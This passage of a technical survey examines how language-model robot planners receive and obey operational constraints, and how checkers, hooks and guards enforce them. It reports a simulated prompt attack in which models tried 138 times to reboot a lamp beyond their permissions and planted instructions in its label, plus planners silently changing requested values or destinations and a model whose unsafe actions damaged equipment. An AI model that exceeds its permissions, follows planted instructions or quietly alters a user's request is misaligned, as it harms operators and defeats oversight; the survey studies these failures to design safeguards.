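The numbers mattered most when a robot had to move objects. Without them, success at rearranging objects on one floor fell from 28.4% to 9.2%. In the navigation and perception tasks, the models did fairly well with words alone, probably because names such as "wheel" and "leg" in the URDF file show how a robot moves.

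This experiment is now mainly of historical interest, and its design favoured the résumé. Chen and colleagues selected tasks in which each robot could complete only some of the steps, so choosing the right robot was essential. The experiment couldn't test load limits, because the simulator attached objects to the gripper on contact, whatever they weighed. The shortened URDF file also omits the section that normally contains the masses of the robot's parts. The result therefore supports giving planners numerical reach limits, but it isn't evidence about the other fields.

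In a newer approach, users supply facts that are missing from the files. In August 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a specification for connecting AI agents to laboratory instruments, robot arms and other devices. Each device has a driver, software that translates simple commands such as "read" and "write" into the device's own commands. Users describe the device in natural-language tags, either by writing them or by answering an agent's questions. The driver turns the tags into a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits the system will enforce.

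The tags can record knowledge that was previously in paper manuals or in somebody's memory, such as the weight of a robot arm. As SiliconANGLE notes, a laboratory could also limit the strength of a microscope's laser to protect its samples. But the agent could reintroduce guesses during the interview by filling in an answer the user didn't give, so a person should read the finished file.

The file may not contain everything an agent needs, though Anthropic says it gives an agent "everything it needs to know to operate the device". In one of Anthropic's own examples, researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech had to explain to Claude, Anthropic's model, that foam in protein samples was causing errors and that changing the software wouldn't help. That fact concerned the samples, so a description of the instrument might well have omitted it. A corridor's closing time would be just as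 hard to place in a file about a single device.

The preview began with a group of research laboratories and manufacturers. The standard works with other companies' language models as well as with Claude (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic plans to make the standard open source after the preview, but does not seem to have done so by early December 2026. Until it publishes the specification, outsiders can't check whether the reference file has fields for units, sources or permissions. Universal Robots plans to support the standard, and Doosan Robotics is testing it with its robot arms.

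### Formats with permissions and shared resources

Yang's Device Context Protocol is for small devices such as lamps and locks. Its manifest gives each number a unit and, where needed, a permitted range. Every command requires a named permission, such as `lamp.write`. When a session begins, the language model gets a token that lists its permissions and expires after a set time. A program called the Bridge checks each command against the manifest and the token before sending anything to the device. Some commands allow a dry run, in which the device predicts the result without acting.

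Yang tested the checks with a simulated attack on a smart lamp. Five language models, given prompts that encouraged improper commands, produced 675 calls. They tried to reboot the lamp 138 times in response to prompts designed to make them exceed their permissions. The Bridge blocked every attempt, while the standard MCP checks blocked none. How often the models tried is a more useful finding than the Bridge's perfect score, which is unsurprising because the token didn't include permission to reboot.

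The range checks blocked only 11% of the calls in the category that asked for out-of-range values, largely because the models had already changed the numbers. When asked to set the brightness to 200, for instance, a model would usually send 100. This is harmless for a lamp, but a range check can't detect that a planner has changed the user's request without saying so.

In an early run of the experiment, the manifest format had no way to restrict the length or content of text, so malicious instructions could pass into the lamp's label. After Yang added fields for both, the Bridge blocked 78% of the calls that followed attempts to plant such instructions. The checks added no measurable delay.

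Permissions in this protocol apply to whole commands. A token can allow or forbid `navigate_to`, but it can't forbid navigation only in the pharmacy corridor after 22:00. Similarly, a range can't express a maximum load that depends on how far the arm is extended.

Qin and colleagues' proposed format covers more of the hospital record. Their contract for an Embodied Capability Module (ECM) has six parts: inputs and outputs, behaviour, resources, permissions, recovery from failure, and version. In their example, a grasping skill requires an open gripper and a target less than a metre away. The skill reserves the gripper, needs permission to work within half a metre of a person, and hands over to a human after three failures. Before installation, a program checks that the robot has the required hardware, that the site's policy allows the requested permissions, and that no installed module has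 already reserved the same resource.

Qin and colleagues tested whether such contracts could have predicted real faults between robot software modules. For two collections of documented bugs, they wrote contracts from the modules' published interfaces and ran a checking program finalized in advance. It predicted 10 of 32 faults in the first collection and 10 of 16 in the second. Simpler checks of data types and communication settings found at most 19%. The program raised no false alarms on combinations known to work.

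The contracts made one of their clearest gains in predicting conflicts over exclusive resources. They predicted two of the four in the second collection, and every simpler check missed all four. The sample is small, but the result makes sense because a data type can't show that two programs need the same wheels. The contracts also caught three of six behavioural faults, but ROS 2's own communication software would have detected the same three.

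The permission fields have no such support, because neither collection contained a documented fault caused by conflicting permissions. Qin and colleagues justify those fields by citing safety standards. Permission faults may be rare, or they may seldom reach public bug reports because the software appears to work. Either way, the test concerned incompatible modules, so it can't show how much the fields would help a language model plan.

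Gao and colleagues' vial contract is the most thorough about evidence. Before reporting success, the robot must observe that the vial is in the new slot and that the old slot and the gripper are empty. However, the contract has no fields for energy or for who may order the transfer. It is also an illustration, and the survey reports no trial of it.

The table compares the formats by the constraints they cover. A dash means that the published description mentions no such field.

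| Format | Physical limits | Exclusive use | Permissions | Battery energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot résumé, Chen and colleagues | movement, sensing, arm's reach | – | – | – |
| Skill definition, ROS4HRI | – | – | – | – |
| Robot Context Protocol, Lee and Lau | ranges, in error messages | refuses a duplicate of a running action | by user and address | – |
| Device Context Protocol, Yang | range for each parameter | – | by command | – |
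| ECM contract, Qin and colleagues | workspace, forces, required hardware | reserved hardware | zones, distance to people, data | – |
| Vial contract, Gao and colleagues | compatible gripper and load | arm, gripper, slot, shared area | – | – |
| Model Hardware Standard, Anthropic | device facts and enforced limits | – | – | – |

The energy column is empty, although flat batteries are a common problem for mobile robots. Part of the gap is because some of these formats are for lamps or fixed laboratory equipment. Energy use also depends on the floor, the load and the age of the battery, so a developer can't supply one figure for every site. Ye and Tan's cost field could hold watt-hours per metre, but someone would still have to measure them by driving the hospital robot along its corridors with and without a cooler.

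## Formal models compared with plain-language descriptions

Researchers disagree about how much work is necessary to write constraint records and keep them current. Some want a formal model, written in a notation with exact rules that a program can compute with. Others think ordinary sentences and a few checks in the code are enough for a language model. Much of the debate comes from factory automation, where engineers distinguish a capability (what a machine can do) from a skill (the program that does it).

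### Comments and checks in the code

The main objection to formal models is that they are hard to build. Vieira da Silva and colleagues argue that such models take a lot of work, are easy to get wrong and require specialist knowledge, and that language models can't readily use the result. They instead put the same information into the code of MCP tools. Each capability becomes a function with typed arguments and return values, and comments give the units, purpose and limits.

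They divide constraints into two kinds. A property constraint concerns one capability, such as a maximum drill diameter of 50. The function can enforce it with an assertion, a line of code that stops the function with an error if a condition is false. For the invented hospital robot, the load limit might look like this:

```
def pick(object):
    """Picks up an object. The load limit depends on reach."""
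    assert mass_kg(object) <= load_limit_kg(reach_to(object)), \
        "too heavy at this reach"
```

A planner that ignores the comment still runs into the assertion. (Python skips assertions in its optimised mode, so a real robot should raise an ordinary error instead.)

A transition constraint links several capabilities, as in "may only be used after Capability X". No single function can check it, because a function has no record of what the others have done. Vieira da Silva and colleagues therefore leave transition constraints as text for the language model to interpret.

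In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 planned with three tools: a table of recommended spindle speeds, a drill and a mobile robot. It completed all four scenarios. When a user requested a diameter that was not in the table, the tool returned an error and the model prompted the user for a supported one. When the workpiece was at the wrong station, the model had the robot fetch it first. When a user wrote "stainless steel" and the table listed only "stainless", the model retried with "stainless".

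This was work in progress, and four successes show only that the approach can work. None of the scenarios gave the model a reason to break a written rule about order. The drill needed a spindle speed as a parameter, so it was natural to look up the speed first. The "stainless" correction was convenient but still a guess. If the user's steel had needed a different speed from the table's "stainless" entry, the drill would have run at the wrong speed without failing any assertion, because "stainless" was a valid value.

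This division is a safety problem because it gives transition constraints weaker protection, however serious the consequences of breaking them. An assertion would check the hospital robot's load limit, but the rule "visit the disinfection point before Ward 3" would only be written as a sentence, and planners sometimes break rules included in their instructions. Vieira da Silva and colleagues suggest adding a second language-model agent as a verifier, but in the hidden-PDDL experiment described earlier, a reviewer based on the same model made almost no difference.

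The weakness comes from placing the check inside a single function, which can't enforce the disinfection rule alone. A program that receives every call could enforce it by recording visits to the disinfection point. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026), which also uses MCP tools, points to a related gap in the earlier design, which did not cover coordination between agents while the machines are running.

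### Models that a planner can compute with

A formal model takes more work to write than a plain-language description, but a conventional planner can use it to find a plan, prove that the plan is the shortest possible or show that no plan exists. *From Capability Models to Automated Planning* (Nabizada, Wirt and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that generates such a model in PDDL from files that a factory may already have. The files follow the Asset Administration Shell (AAS), an industrial standard for describing equipment, including its properties, capabilities and connections to other equipment. Two of the researchers, Vieira da Silva and Gehlhoff, also worked on the MCP approach.

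An engineer writes one file for each type of component. The program loads all the files together, so that a conveyor belt's file can refer to a fact defined in the carrier's file. It then makes five passes:

1. It collects the types of object, such as carriers and conveyor belts.
2. It collects the facts that can be true or false, such as a carrier being on a belt.
3. It builds the actions from the capabilities.
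4. It lists the individual objects, such as each of the four carriers.
5. It adds the starting situation and the goals.

The program uses labels in the files to build each action, so the engineer never has to read or write PDDL. A condition labelled "Requirement" becomes a precondition, and one labelled "Assurance" becomes an effect. A second label marks whether the condition has to be true or false. For example, the generated `move` action requires a loaded carrier on one belt and a free belt next to it. Its effects put the carrier on the second belt and remove it from the first.

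Nabizada and colleagues tried this on a model of the Festo MPS 500, a small production line for teaching and research with 30 conveyor sections and seven stations. No physical machine was involved. The program generated the PDDL files in about 0.3 seconds, and a standard planner then found the shortest plan for making and shipping one thermometer. They repeated this for four layouts, which differed only in the shortcuts across the middle of the conveyor ring:

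| Shortcuts | Shortest plan |
|---|---|
| Upper and lower | 35 steps |
| Lower only | 35 steps |
| Upper only | 59 steps |
| None | 65 steps |

The thermometer's carrier never uses a shortcut, because it has to pass every station on the outer ring. The lower shortcut helps by letting empty carriers move out of that carrier's way. An engineer could easily miss this in a drawing, and a language model reading plain-language descriptions of the same equipment could not have guaranteed that 35 steps was the minimum.

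The 0.3 seconds doesn't include the time spent writing the nine AAS files by hand, for which Nabizada and colleagues give no figure. People who hold the first position object to this manual work. Reusing the files spreads the work across layouts, since each new layout required changes only to the facts about which belts connect. Planning time could also be a problem. The planner needed between 7 and 219 seconds per layout to prove that it had the shortest plan, though a planner that accepts any valid plan would normally be faster.

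For operational constraints, the most serious limitation is that the program converts only true-or-false facts. The standards behind the AAS files can also hold numbers and durations, but Nabizada and colleagues leave converting these to future work. A `pick` action generated for the hospital robot could require an empty gripper, but it would omit the arm's load limit and the battery reserve, which would remain only in the equipment file. An engineer could work around this by adding a fact such as "this arm can lift this cooler", but would have to update it whenever the gripper or the cooler changed.

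A system can sometimes use both formal models and plain-language descriptions. According to *Semantic Modeling for World-Centered Architectures* (2026), software can generate an MCP server automatically from a well-designed formal model, so the language model's plain descriptions would come from the same formal model that the planner uses. In *Capability-Driven Skill Generation with LLMs* (2025), by Vieira da Silva, Köcher and colleagues, an engineer supplies a formal capability model and describes the robot's behaviour in ordinary sentences, and a language model writes the skill's code to fit both. The sentences are necessary because the formal model specifies the skill's inputs and outputs, but not what the robot should do in between.

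### Plain rules translated into code

In a third approach, people write rules in ordinary language, a language model translates each rule once, and a conventional program applies the translation. The language model can still mistranslate a rule, but people can check one translation more easily than every plan. The natural-language tags in Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard are a related idea.

In *Don't Do That!*, Seffo, Djuhera and colleagues (2025) built STPR, a system that uses a language model to turn navigation constraints into code. In one scenario, a robot without a temperature sensor has to reach a room while keeping a safe distance from the room's fireplace. The language model writes a Python function that takes a position and returns "True" if the robot may not go there. The software picks 1,000 points in the forbidden area and adds them to the map as imaginary obstacles. An ordinary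 path-planning program then finds a way around them, here through a different door.

STPR gave the right answer in all ten runs of each of four simulated scenarios, including two where the right answer was that no permitted route existed. When GPT-4o drew a route directly on a picture of the house, it succeeded only in the scenario with a hidden hole. The mechanical part of STPR can also fail. With 100 points instead of 1,000, it produced invalid routes in the fireplace and security-camera scenarios, probably because the points were too far apart to keep the robot out.

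The fireplace prompt also shows how much a translator may have to decide. It gives a heat intensity of 1,000, a "dissipation factor" of 0.5 and a safe level of 50, and asks for a hemispherical model of the heat, but it doesn't give a formula. Here are two that a model might choose, where d is the distance in metres:

> 1,000 × e^(−0.5d) = 50 at d ≈ 6.0 m
>
> 1,000 × e^(−0.5d²) = 50 at d ≈ 2.4 m

Either formula would produce working code, and the path planner would follow it exactly. A log of the robot's movements would show full compliance even if 2.4 metres was too close.

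Guo, Kingston and Kavraki (2024), in *CaStL*, translate rules about the order of actions as well. One of their examples is a rule that the robot must visit all the other rooms before the backyard. CaStL first has the language model replace vague references with names from the map, so that "the one with the largest bed" becomes a room number. The model then sorts the request into goals, permanent prohibitions and rules about order. It rewrites an order rule in a fixed form, "Do not … until …", and turns that into Python code for the planner. Simplified, the code for the backyard rule is:

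```
all_visited = visited(kitchen) and visited(bedroom1)
              and visited(bedroom2) and visited(restroom)
block move(living_room, backyard) when not all_visited
```

If the model left out the word `not`, the planner would block the backyard once the robot had visited every room on the list, so the robot would have to go there too early. The code would still run, the robot would still visit every room and the backyard, and the software would record the task as complete. Only someone who checked the order of the visits would find the mistake.

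The correct code could also fail in a different house. It blocks only the move from the living room, so a robot could break the rule by entering from the kitchen. A hospital's disinfection rule would have the same gap if the translation covered the main entrance to Ward 3 but not the service lift.

Guo and colleagues found that the model sometimes confused a condition with its opposite. CaStL has the model check that its code matches the instruction, but it may misread the rule the same way both times. In tests with GPT-4o, CaStL found a correct sequence of actions in 82% to 100% of trials when the request contained only goals, and in 64% to 100% when it also contained a prohibition and a rule about order. Each figure comes from only 11 trials.

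The translations also depended on the worked examples in the prompt. When Guo and colleagues replaced kitchen examples with block-stacking ones, success on kitchen tasks with prohibitions fell from 91% to 18% in one setting and from 82% to 27% in another. So someone who knows the notation may still have to write examples for each new type of site, which brings back some of the work of using a formal model.

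Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are hard to notice. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) gave six models from 2025 a formal description of a planning domain and 90 plain-language goals to translate. Half of the goals could not be expressed in that domain, and the correct response was to say so. The models were right in 92% to 96% of cases. Of the roughly 33 wrong answers, only one had invalid syntax, while 18 were formal goals written for requests that had no correct translation. This could happen at a hospital if its record had no field for tilt and somebody added the rule "keep the cooler upright".

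Success rates may be much lower when models translate more than a goal. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that over 96% of PDDL translations had valid syntax, but only 25% to 34% had the right meaning on the Planetarium benchmark. When Huang and colleagues added one-sentence constraints to puzzles, performance also fell by roughly half for models that translate.

A planner exposes some errors in a formal model. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a missing object or an incomplete starting situation can make a problem invalid or unsolvable. An overly strict rule may also leave the planner without a plan, which prompts someone to investigate, but an overly lenient rule makes a plan easier to find, so planning does not reveal the error. Errors about time can also be hard to notice. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal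 Specification* (2025), a study of aerospace requirements, describes a formula in which GPT-4o listed the right outputs but left out that they only had to occur eventually.

No program can fully check a translation against the original sentence, because it would need a correct formal version of the sentence to compare with. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* suggests a partial solution of producing two translations and searching for a situation in which they disagree. A person can then settle that case. The pharmacy manager may not read Python, but can say whether a loaded robot may use the corridor at 23:00 without an escort. This doesn't help if both translations contain the same error.

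### Whether stronger models still need the metadata

All three approaches assume that the planner chooses from a list of skills. If a strong model can use the camera images and control the arm directly, the list and the constraints attached to it may be unnecessary.

Part of this objection is well supported. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot at the data company Toloka. With direct control, Astra put the right one of three objects into the right one of two containers in 90% of attempts. When it had to choose predefined motions from text descriptions, it succeeded in 25% of attempts at an easier task with one object and one container. Each test had only 20 scenes. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) measured 98% success in simulation with direct control on ten tasks,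 most of them simple pick-and-place. These results fit the earlier finding that Astra did better with a robot's native controls than with packaged skills.

Harder tasks are still a problem. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Astra on the 42 simulated tasks of the RoboDojo benchmark. It succeeded in 22% of 2,100 trials, ahead of all 40 specialised robot policies on the public leaderboard. In a separate evaluation, *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured 27% on RoboDojo and 40% on physical robots. Astra often understood a task but did not foresee the physical effects of its actions. In one case it opened a drawer as instructed, and the drawer then blocked its way to the bowl that belonged inside.

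Zhang and colleagues stopped their tests on physical robots because Astra repeatedly issued unsafe actions, some of which damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. They conclude that such systems need independent safety checks and ways to stop the robot. However, GPT-5.5 had succeeded in less than 1% of the same simulated trials. Models are improving quickly, so the case for constraint records shouldn't depend on Astra's mistakes.

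Direct control still relied on metadata, but the constraints moved from the descriptions of individual skills to the description of the robot. Zhang and colleagues' prompt gave Astra the arms' reach, the table's height and the units to use. It also listed an allowed range for every coordinate, such as 0.7 to 1.565 metres for height, and conventional software rejected any target outside the range or out of reach. In Zhou and colleagues' system, the controller checked the joint limits.

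A model can infer some missing facts from what it observes. Zhang and colleagues reversed all three coordinate axes in eight scenes that Astra had already solved, without explaining the change. Astra still succeeded in four. In one of these, it wrote after looking through the wrist camera that it had confused forward and back. The allowed ranges in the tool description had also changed sign, which may have helped Astra.

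A robot can learn a missing fact by watching when that fact has a visible effect. A camera can show the hospital robot where the cooler is, whether its handle is free and whether a person is in the way. A force sensor can estimate the cooler's weight as the arm lifts it. But sensors can't reveal the battery reserve or who is allowed to send samples. The arm's rated load is hard to discover even by experience, because an overloaded arm may lift the cooler many times before its gears wear out. The robot also can't see how long the samples were out of the refrigerator before it arrived.

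Better vision and control don't change this. If the pharmacy corridor has no sign and its door is open, it looks the same at 22:10 as it did at 21:50. Astra could correct its coordinates because the arm ended up in the wrong place, but a robot that drives through a closed corridor gets no such evidence of its mistake.

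## Checking a plan against the record before the robot moves

A robot gets no warning when it drives through a closed corridor, so another part of its software has to stop it first. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, which describes the robot system Thea, distinguishes advice from contracts. Advice is text that a language model reads and may ignore. Ordinary software enforces a contract by handling the model's tool calls, which it can refuse. The rule "Closed to loaded robots from 22:00" is advice if it appears only in the prompt, and becomes part of a contract once a program checks every planned trip against it and blocks those that break it.

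In Thea, a rule that the model "must never be trusted to follow" goes into a hook, which is code that runs before or after a call. Before the robot's base moves, a hook takes a fresh reading of the distance to nearby obstacles. It shortens a movement that would go too far, and blocks navigation if no direction is clear. The model also receives these distances before it chooses a movement, which should improve its choices, but the hook works even if the model ignores them. A constraint record can likewise be given to the model before it chooses a movement and enforced by a hook before the robot moves.

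### The checking procedure

A checker is a conventional program that compares a plan with the record and the current state. For the invented hospital robot, it could work as follows:

1. Parse the plan into skill calls, and refuse it if any call is unreadable.
2. Confirm that every skill exists and that every parameter has the right type.
3. Read the time, the battery charge, the robot's position and the contents of the gripper, and discard readings that are too old.
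4. Go through the calls in order. Test each call's preconditions, then apply its effects to predict the state in which the next call will start.
5. Add up the energy and time for the whole job, including the return to the charger, and compare the predicted charge with the reserve after every step.
6. Test the permissions, using the identity of the person who ordered the job and the time at which the robot will reach each restricted area.
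7. Accept the plan, or return every condition that failed, with the numbers involved.
8. After a refusal, let the planner submit a new plan. After a set number of refusals, pass the job to a person.
9. Repeat the relevant tests just before each call, using fresh readings, and keep testing during long calls.

Steps 4 to 6 rely on predictions, because the robot has not yet picked anything up or driven anywhere. That is why step 9 is necessary. The table shows what the checker can use at each stage:

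| Condition | Before the job | Just before a step | During the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm can lift the cooler | recorded mass, planned reach | measured reach | force sensor |
| Battery will last | estimate for the round trip | current charge, estimate for the rest | current charge |
| Corridor is open | predicted arrival | updated arrival | clock at the door |
| Gripper holds the cooler | assumed after `pick` | sensor | sensor |

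The reason returned in step 7 affects what the planner does next. In *BT-Agent*, Hübel, Lilja and colleagues (2026) measured this with a robot system whose checks normally report which condition failed. When they cut the report to the skill's name and status, the success rate on 161 tasks in a text-based simulation fell by 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the size of the language model. The checks were the same in both versions, so the difference came from the explanation.

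### The sample cooler at 21:50

Suppose the sample cooler is in a second laboratory, 120 metres from the pharmacy corridor and 400 metres from Ward 3. The robot is on a charger in the laboratory. At 21:50 its battery holds 160 Wh, which is 60 Wh above the reserve. At the record's rates for driving loaded and returning empty, the trip needs:

> 400 × 0.09 + 400 × 0.07 = 36 + 28 = 64 Wh

The robot is 4 Wh short. The planner also wants to pick up the cooler from the back of a deep bench, with the arm at full reach, where the cooler is over the load limit. The checker refuses the plan and returns both problems:

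```
refused at 21:50
battery: 160 Wh available, 164 Wh needed with reserve
         short by 4 Wh
         waiver: shift supervisor
pick:    4.2 kg at full reach, limit 3.0 kg
         limit with arm tucked in: 5.0 kg
```

The planner can solve the weight problem by parking closer to the cooler and keeping the arm tucked in, if the bench allows it. To solve the battery problem, it can charge the robot at 100 W before leaving. If the message had been only "battery too low", the planner would have had to guess how much charge to add, as the planner for DFKI's plant-scanning robot did. Even a modest target of 35%, or 175 Wh, would be too high here:

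| Event | Charge to 35% | Charge 4 Wh |
|---|---|---|
| Charging starts | 21:50:00 | 21:50:00 |
| Charging ends | 21:59:00 | 21:52:24 |
| Robot has the cooler, after 1 minute | 22:00:00 | 21:53:24 |
| Robot reaches the corridor, at 0.6 m/s | 22:03:20 | 21:56:44 |

The checker rejects the first version because the loaded robot would arrive after the corridor closed. It can accept the second if the robot also leaves the corridor in time. Driving through a 50-metre corridor would take 83 seconds, so the robot would be out by 21:58:07.

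That leaves almost two minutes to spare. Each additional watt-hour takes 36 seconds to charge, so the robot could add about 3 Wh as a margin for lifting the cooler or waiting at a door. If the integrator wants a larger margin, the planner can schedule a longer charge and request a staff escort.

A longer charge makes the battery rule easier to meet and the corridor rule harder, so a checker that tested only one of them would approve a plan that broke the other. An experienced technician might see the conflict, but it is easy to miss in a plan that just adds `charge(35)` before the original four lines.

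### Preventing invalid plans during generation

A checker can also act before there is a complete plan to check. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Constrained decoding changes those probabilities so that the model cannot write an invalid plan. Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Ctrl*, apply this to robot planning with the following rule:

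> p(next token, given the constraints) ∝ p(next token) × p(the finished plan can meet the constraints, given that token)

The second factor is zero if a token leaves no valid way to finish the plan. For example, the model can't write an action that puts a plate in a closed dishwasher until it has written one that opens the dishwasher. The method tracks the format of the text token by token and the state of the room action by action. Tracking both together would need 107 terabytes of memory for a typical task, while tracking them separately takes less than 2 gigabytes.

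Yidou-Weng and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated household tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model:

| Constraints | Plans that ran to the end | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0% |
| Format only | 1% | 0% |
| Format, preconditions and goals | 100% | 47% |

On a physical arm, all 60 of the constrained model's plans for three tabletop tasks were valid, compared with 3 of 60 from an unconstrained model. The arm completed 51 of the 60 plans. The other nine failed because of perception or grasping errors, which no constraint on the text could prevent.

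Much of this improvement came from the written constraints. In a different household benchmark, a simple search program with the same constraints and no language model completed 83.8% of tasks. Llama 3 8B completed 90.4% with the constraints and 21.3% without them. With only the format constrained, 97.3% of the plans ran to the end, but only 1.4% completed the task. The format rules contained no information about the goal, and the model tended to write the shortest plan they allowed. A checker that tests only whether a plan can run would accept many such plans.

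Constrained decoding can enforce some rules in the hospital record, such as "gripper empty", but it can't handle arbitrary arithmetic on continuous quantities such as battery charge. An integrator could round the charge to a few levels, but this would reduce accuracy and add states to track. Constrained decoding also needs access to the model's token probabilities, so it is easiest to use with a model that the hospital runs itself.

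If the software proves that no valid plan exists, it drops the preconditions and enforces only the format. That may be reasonable in a benchmark where every task needs an answer, but it would be dangerous for a hospital robot, which should refuse the job and report which conditions conflict.

### Checking the whole plan

URML, the Universal Robot Language, is an open-source language for robot programs that software can check before any motor moves. Its validator makes five passes over a program:

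1. It checks the types of the arguments.
2. It compares the program with the robot's declared capabilities.
3. It applies the site's safety limits, such as areas the robot may not enter.
4. It checks that values pass correctly from one step to another.
5. It applies a compliance policy, which can restrict the origin of the robot's parts, for example.

The validator either accepts the program or returns a structured, machine-readable error. The project's documentation reports tests of the software but no comparison of robots with and without it.

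In a forum post, *Where does an intent-validation layer sit relative to Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard*, URML's maintainer argues for checking the whole program. A limit on individual calls "catches the fifth action of a bad plan", after the robot has carried out the first four. The cooler delivery could fail this way if each call were checked separately. The robot starts with 160 Wh, and the outward trip passes because it leaves 124 Wh. The return trip would leave 96 Wh, so the checker rejects it and the robot is stuck at Ward 3.

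The maintainer also argues for keeping a site's limits separate from the manufacturer's, so that the site can set stricter ones. A hospital could then limit its robots to 0.5 metres per second without editing a file that the manufacturer may replace at the next update.

A check of the whole plan catches only violations of the conditions it tests. In *Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent*, Salfity, Anderson and Pryor (2026) had language models write behavior trees, which are branching plans that specify what the robot does when a step succeeds or fails. The model fetches a list of skills and permitted tree structures from the robot over MCP. The robot's software checks the finished tree and returns specific errors, and the model may try up to five more times.

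With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 98% to 100% of trees passed the check on the first attempt. The smaller Gemma 4 31B did less well. When it had no ready-made tree fragments to copy, 22 of its 60 main tasks failed during execution, after the tree had passed. Typical errors included trying to grasp an object while already holding one. The check missed such errors because it covered names, types and structure but did not predict the state after each step. Ready-made fragments reduced failures during execution to 3 of 60. Salfity and colleagues did not test the system without the check, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the check itself improved the results.

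A plan can also pass the check because it is for a different task from the one requested. Salfity and colleagues made ten requests that the robot's skills could not fulfil. The models refused only five to seven of them, depending on the model and the robot. When asked to call an elevator, one model wrote a plan to drive somewhere and wait. The robot could have carried out every step, but this would not have called the elevator. To catch this kind of mistake, a checker would have to compare the plan's predicted result with the request.

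### Checking each step at dispatch

Some facts are not yet known when the planner writes its plan. *Physical Agentic AI* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated rescue in which a drone finds a person and a wheeled robot drives to that position. Because the drone has not found the person yet, the planner writes `navigate_to(target="victim")`, and a checker supplies the coordinates just before the wheeled robot leaves.

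The checker sends a step to a robot only if:

- the robot has the skill;
- the parameters are valid and match the user's request;
- the step is next in the approved sequence;
- the robot's current state meets the preconditions;
- any value that was missing from the plan is now available and valid.

Liu and colleagues compared this system with three versions that had no checker, all using GPT-5.4 mini as the planner. They ran 20 scenarios in the rescue simulation and 20 with a second team, in which a humanoid loads objects onto a four-legged robot. For the second team, they replaced the physical robots with software stand-ins. Twelve scenarios in each set were normal and eight contained a deliberate fault. The table shows the percentage of steps sent to the robots that a checker should have blocked:

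| System | Drone and wheeled robot | Humanoid and four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| No skill list | 53% | 94% |
| Skill list | 23% | 29% |
| Skill list and sequence rules | 23% | 26% |
| Same information, with checker | 0% | 0% |

To rule out differences between plans as the cause, Liu and colleagues also ran the same set of plans for the second team with and without the checker. The share of faulty steps sent to the robots was 25.7% (9 of 35) without the checker and zero with it.

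In the rescue simulation without the checker, all eight faulty steps got through, and six of them made a robot move. When one fault corrupted the position reported by the drone, a planner without the checker tended to estimate the position from the surrounding text and send the robot there. The checker found no valid coordinates and kept the robot where it was.

Liu and colleagues chose faults that their checks could detect, so the zeros are less impressive than they look. The comparison is also not a pure test of whether planners obey rules in a prompt, because six of the eight rescue faults, such as a robot becoming unavailable, could be detected only when a step was about to run. The experiment is strong evidence for the narrower claim that a better prompt cannot replace a check for facts that appear after planning. This would also be true of a stronger language model.

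Extra information also made one kind of mistake harder to see. When the instruction was "carry the red cube to the rooftop helipad", which was not on the robots' list of places, the planner with the fullest prompt substituted the ordinary drop-off point. The skill and the destination were both valid, so the checker rejected the plan only because it had a rule against replacing a destination the user had specified. The hospital robot needs the same rule, or its planner could send the samples to Ward 2 when Ward 3 is closed.

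Liu and colleagues generate the planner's prompt and the checker's rules from the same files. An integrator who changes a rule therefore updates both, so the planner does not keep following the old rule and proposing plans that the checker will reject.

For a single arm, a check at dispatch can include the exact movement. *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (Hong, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes a pouring robot that checks the types, ranges and object names in each call, then rehearses the movement in a 3D model of the scene to look for collisions. The robot succeeded in 29 of 40 pouring trials. All the alternative language-model versions kept the checks, so the trials don't measure how much the checks helped. In a separate test with fruit, a movement passed the rehearsal but the arm still hit something, because the camera's estimate of an object's position was wrong.

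### Checking while the robot moves

`navigate_to(ward_3)` is a single call that lasts several minutes. If people in a hallway delay the robot, it may reach the pharmacy corridor at 22:01 even though every check before departure was correct. The checker therefore has to test the rule again at the corridor door.

BT-Agent, which Hübel and colleagues ran on a Boston Dynamics Spot, uses behavior trees for this. Developers write each skill in advance as a fixed tree. Besides preconditions, a skill has guards, which are conditions that must hold for it to continue once it has started. The software tests every guard each time it updates the tree, many times during a movement, without calling the language model. The model can choose a skill and its parameters, but it can't change or switch off the guards.

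With a simulated battery level of 9%, the software refused to start navigation, and the planner reported the problem and gave up the task. When the simulated level fell to 5% during a drive, the robot stopped, sat down and stayed there. In nine interventions during movement, the speed command reached zero after a median of 19 milliseconds. When the planner then chose another action, it took 3.2 to 3.9 seconds to do so. At its loaded speed, the hospital robot would travel about a centimetre in 19 milliseconds and about two metres while waiting for the planner. A real robot also needs time to stop after its speed command reaches zero.

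These interventions are better evidence that the guards help than BT-Agent's overall success rates, because the rival systems in the main comparison used the same checks. The integrator should choose a safe place or action for each guard that can fail, since stopping is not always the right response. Sitting down is sensible for a four-legged robot with a low battery, but a delivery robot that stopped in a fire door would create a new hazard.

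Budgets limit how long a plan step may run. *DynaHarness* (2026) gives every command a maximum number of control steps and a lease, which is permission that expires. A skill does not start if it can't finish within the remaining budget. One group of simulated tasks allows 300 control steps. Picking up and placing an object takes about 230 and turning a knob typically takes 211.5, so the robot cannot do both. It is better to discover this before the first action than after the robot has picked up an object.

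After a refusal, this system can try a different method. When the arm could not push a plate because its gripper was too narrow, the software had it pick up the plate and carry it instead. Success on that task rose from 0% to 40% during development. Across 800 trials, the full system succeeded in 74.0%, compared with 63.9% for a version that replanned only after successful steps. That difference reflects the combined effect of several responses to failure, including substitution and recovery, so it does not show how much the budgets contributed.

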